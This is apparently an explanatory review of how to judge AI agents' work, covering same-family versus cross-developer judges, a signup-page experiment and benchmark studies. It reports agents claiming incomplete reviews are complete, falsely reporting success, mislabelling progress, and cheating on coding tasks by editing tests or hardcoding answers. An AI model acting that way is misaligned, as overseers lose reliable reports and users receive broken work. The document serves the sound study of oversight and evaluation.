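People use "role separation" for three different arrangements: different prompts on one model, different models from one family, and models from different developers.

Changing a model's prompt changes the criteria it applies but not what it learned in training. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* gave one model different professions and functions through prompts, but polarisation still grew. When Lu and colleagues had models check their own solutions, the strong reasoning models gained almost nothing, because they often already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's.

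A different model from the same family does somewhat better. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had a second model audit the judgments of Qwen2.5-72B when the prompt contained misleading cues. When the cue was a false appeal to authority, an auditor from the same family raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. GPT-4o, from a different developer, was the better auditor on three of the four kinds of cue. Lu and colleagues also found a gain within families, but as models got better at solving problems, they accepted more of their own family's wrong answers.

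Using a checker from a different developer gave the largest gains in Lu and colleagues' comparison, and the gains were larger when the checker's own solutions were less similar to the ones it was checking. Some of that advantage may come from which solutions were checked. A strong model's own answers are mostly right, which leaves little room for improvement, whereas the other families included weaker models that made more mistakes.

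The developer's name is still a poor guide to whether a particular pair of models will work well together. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, compared 18 models from six developers on failings such as sycophancy and false balance. The developers ranked fairly consistently, but models from one developer differed from each other about as much as the developers did. For example, Meta's models had the worst average for false balance, but one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, did better than all three Claude models. Bosnjakovic explicitly does not recommend mixing providers as a safety measure on this evidence. An operator would learn more by collecting some of the generator's known mistakes and counting how many each candidate judge approves.

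The benefit also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A judge can check a completed Sudoku without being able to solve it, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. No developer's model could have learned in training that this particular lamp shop allows 7 days.

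## Does a judge that checks outside evidence help?

Looking up the lamp shop's policy would have immediately shown that the 30-day answer was wrong, while a panel of judges that shared the assumption could have approved it unanimously. Outside evidence helps most when the work itself doesn't contain the facts needed to judge it. This evidence can also mislead, because tests miss faults and a badly chosen measure rewards the wrong thing. Real outcomes can also take weeks to arrive.

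### Three ways to judge a signup page

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* compared three ways of judging the same agent. The agent edited a small website's landing page, signup steps and marketing text to get more people to sign up. In each run it proposed six changes, one after another. If the evaluator accepted a change, it went live. Otherwise the program restored the last accepted version and told the agent why the change was rejected.

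Only the evaluator differed:

- The first relied on the agent's own report and accepted any real edit that the agent explained.
- The second was a stronger model that read the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to reject by default, and they warned that decorative additions could cost signups.
- The third accepted a change only if measured signups rose.

A simulator supplied the signups. It read four properties of the page (whether it had a clear signup button, its file size, the number of steps and the length of the text) and calculated how many of a fixed group of visitors would sign up. At the start of every run, the researchers confirmed that the agent could not reach the simulator over the network.

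Each evaluator judged 18 changes over three runs. The agent claimed that all 54 changes would raise signups, but 56% of them did not. The table gives average signups over three runs, from a starting point of 33.3.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Real improvements rejected | Signups, best version | Signups, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 18 of 18 | 56% | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
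| Stronger model | 9 of 18 | 44% | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 8 of 18 | 0% | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

When the agent accepted its own changes, it lost 19% of the signups its best version had reached. In one run, its first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added an email field, a customer testimonial and a line about the site's popularity, and signups fell to 91. Even so, these runs ended with more than twice the signups they started with, because in every run the agent first found a large improvement.

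The stronger model was more selective, but 44% of the changes it accepted were regressions and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. It approved a restyled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change, and signups fell by 23. It could work out the page's new size from the files, but not how visitors would react.

Those percentages come from small samples, four changes out of nine (44%) and three out of eight (38%). A judge that accepted nine of the 18 changes at random would pick at least as many improvements about 32% of the time, so the experiment can't show that this judge was better than chance, or how much better another judge might be. One of the three rejections was defensible. The agent had removed email verification, and the model objected that this would only add unverified signups. The researchers agree that the objection makes sense for a real website.

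### Does the agent need the numbers?

The third evaluator also gave the agent the number of signups each change had gained or lost, which might have helped it choose better changes. To test this, the researchers ran a variant that returned only "accept" or "reject". Its final versions averaged 110.0 signups, compared with 113.0 when the agent received the numbers. Individual runs ranged from 104 to 122 without the numbers and from 92 to 130 with them, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from blocking bad changes, though three runs are too few to detect a modest benefit from the numbers.

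### A task the judge could check

In a second task, the page had to meet five requirements, such as containing an email field and having exactly three signup steps. The model judge could now check everything in the files, and it accepted only changes that brought the page closer to the requirements. Self-acceptance still passed every change, and half of them brought no gain. In an earlier version of the experiment, the judge read truncated files, and 17% of its acceptances were wrong. The errors disappeared after the researchers gave it the full files, the changes and its past verdicts.

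The researchers conclude that an evaluator's access to evidence matters more than the evaluator's quality. The contrast between the two tasks fits that conclusion, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, since counting five listed items is easier than predicting how people will behave. A more direct test would give the same judge the measured signups for the original page and check whether its errors disappeared.

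### How much of the result is built in?

Two of the three error rates follow from the design. The first evaluator accepts everything, so its 56% is the agent's rate of unhelpful changes. An agent told to raise signups will submit changes it expects to work, so its 54 claims mainly show how often that expectation was wrong. The third evaluator accepts changes using the same signups that the researchers use to measure its errors, so its rate has to be 0%. It also can't lose its best version.

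The signup totals are more informative. Runs in which the model accepted its own outputs finished about 36 signups below runs judged on outcomes. Half of that gap came from losing the best version, which a gate on measured signups prevents by design. The other half came from a lower peak, which could be chance with only three runs.

The size of the effect also depends on the simulator. If the researchers had programmed its visitors to like testimonials, the agent and the judge would both have looked better. They defend their choice by citing experiments on real websites, in which about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible brought no gain or did harm. Those experiments support the direction of the result but not its size, and the researchers call their study a pilot. They also changed their main measure after registering it. The original definition counted only accepted changes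 that left signups exactly the same, and all three evaluators would have scored zero by it. The researchers disclose the change, and it is sensible to count losses as well.

They had seen something similar in a real deployment, where an agent loop ran a consumer web service for six weeks and judged its own progress. It evaluated 57 of its 61 cycles and accepted all of them, while visits, signups, payments and search indexing stayed at zero or flat. This shows that a loop can keep approving its own work when real measures aren't improving. But self-judgment may not have caused the stagnation. Nobody ran the same service with a different evaluator, and it might have failed to attract users anyway.

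The loop's rule also rewarded new analysis instead of results, so a cycle could pass without any claim that signups had risen. When the operators began to reward real outcomes and had a separate program check them, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. Because the operators changed the rule and the evaluator together, the case can't separate their effects. The paper also doesn't report that signups rose afterward.

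### False claims of success

The signup agent made predictions that turned out to be wrong. Agents also misreport what they have already done, and checking a log or database can reveal those errors.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 recent models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and checked each agent's tool calls to see which files it had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one distinctive line of it. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

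Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for reviews that had opened every file. Reviews that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers had a warning. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't describe everyday work. They also refined the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have counted against Anthropic's models.

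When an agent falsely claims success, a memory that saves its final report would store that claim as fact. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether a model judge could catch such claims by reading the whole run. The 9,876 runs came from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final database with the correct one. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% to 48% of failed retail tasks, and in about 6% of all runs.

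Advani measured the judges by AUROC, here the probability that a judge rates a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. None of the five judge models exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even when given the full task specification. When they compared false successes with honest admissions of failure, they scored worse than chance, at 0.18 to 0.30, because they treated confident wording as a sign of success. In a self-scoring loop, a judge like this would usually score a false claim of success above an honest admission of failure.

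This complicates the lesson of the signup experiment. Advani's judges could read the tool outputs and, in one condition, the exact requirements, but they used this evidence poorly. Giving a judge the evidence may not be enough unless a program also makes the comparison. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

A simple classifier based on word patterns reached 0.83. If staff could review 10% of the runs, it would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags would be false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and used it on retail ones, or the reverse. It also needed past runs with known outcomes to learn from, so it still depends on outside evidence.

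False claims made up only 3% of failures on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the phone. Independent checking may discourage false claims, but telecom was the only domain that allowed it, and it differed from the others in other ways.

Some of the newest models make the opposite mistake and report finished tasks as unfinished. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents on τ²-bench end each message to the customer with a tag for the stage they had reached. After the researchers removed some extra formatting, GPT-6 Astra's tags were correct 100% of the time in the middle of a task but only 48.1% of the time once the task was complete. The wrong tags on completed tasks all named an earlier stage. A loop that relied on these tags would store some successes as unfinished work. Wang and colleagues advise against using an agent's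 own reports alone to decide whether it should continue.

### When the code contains the evidence

Model judges did well in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems and made cheating easy. For example, an agent could edit the tests or write a program that just printed the expected answers. A judge model then read each problem and the agent's final code, while hidden tests checked whether the program worked on new inputs.

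On clearly specified problems, GPT-5 as judge caught every known case of cheating and raised one false alarm. Hidden tests added little. They flagged some honest programs that were slow or mishandled an unusual case, and they passed three of Claude's programs that used shortcuts instead of solving the general problem.

This fits the pattern of the signup experiment, because a table of copied answers is visible in the code. But the judge had to recognise cheating, which is easier than deciding whether an honest program is correct. The main comparison of judges also included only 12 confirmed cases of cheating. The researchers did not read every unflagged program, so they may have missed cases that neither the judges nor the tests caught. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger programs.

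Hidden tests are much more useful for large programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had agents build 30 systems, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. For example, a database's visible tests covered joining tables and grouping results separately, and a hidden test required both in one query. Agents came close to full marks on the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program.

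In one run, an agent was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Instead, it built a 2,900-line table of the visible tests and their answers, which scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The program that managed the run kept the table because its visible score was higher. Deliberate cheating like this was rare. More often, the features worked separately but failed together.

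Using more visible tests narrowed the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 points to 9 for a database but widened it by 25 points for the compiler.

### What tests get wrong

Tests can pass faulty work even if the agent doesn't cheat. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from public projects. On 26 tasks whose original tests were insufficient, the added tests showed that 92 of 584 passing solutions (15.7%) were wrong.

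A correct program may also be unacceptable for reasons that no test covers. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026), four maintainers of such projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who wrote them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, sometimes for poor style and sometimes because the change didn't fix the problem. That figure is adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers, who accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments.

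Tests also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit that found about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, were broken. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, so correct solutions failed, while others checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. If an agent's memory relied on tests like these, some good methods would be recorded as failures, and the agent might then avoid them.

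*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that a check should be practical to use at scale, faithful to what the user wants and hard to exploit, and that most checks have only two of these properties. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only part of what the user wants. Model judges can cover more, but a model trained against a judge learns to exploit it. Expert review is faithful and hard to exploit, but too expensive to use on everything.

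Combining checks can make up for some of these weaknesses. The Qwen team added a judge that removed badly specified training tasks and a monitor that tracked how agents reached their solutions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that agents passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. A model judge can therefore be a useful addition to outside evidence, even if it is a poor substitute.

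### Slow outcomes and bad measures

Some outside checks take very little work. LUCID, for example, only had to run each database query twice. The signup simulator gave an exact answer after every change, but real outcomes usually take longer and vary by chance.

Suppose 1,000 people visit the lamp shop's website each day and 50 of them sign up on average. A change raises the true average to 55. If the shop compares one day before the change with one day after and accepts only increases, random variation will make it reject this improvement about a third of the time. A change that lowers the average to 45 will look like an improvement about 28% of the time. To reject the real improvement only 5% of the time, the shop would need about 11,000 visitors for each version, or 11 days each. During that time, the agent must either wait or build on a change that may be harmful.

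A rule that accepts work only if it increases signups also blocks useful work that leaves signups unchanged, such as tidying the code, and work that lowers them briefly before a larger gain.

More data can't correct a bad measure. The signup simulator rewarded removing email verification because it counted every signup equally, so an evaluator that relied on it would have approved the change that the model judge sensibly rejected. The lamp shop could make the same mistake if it scored its agent's replies by customer satisfaction. A customer whose lamp broke 20 days ago will be happier to hear 30 days than 7, so the wrong answer would get the higher score. A single lookup in the policy database would show that the answer is wrong.
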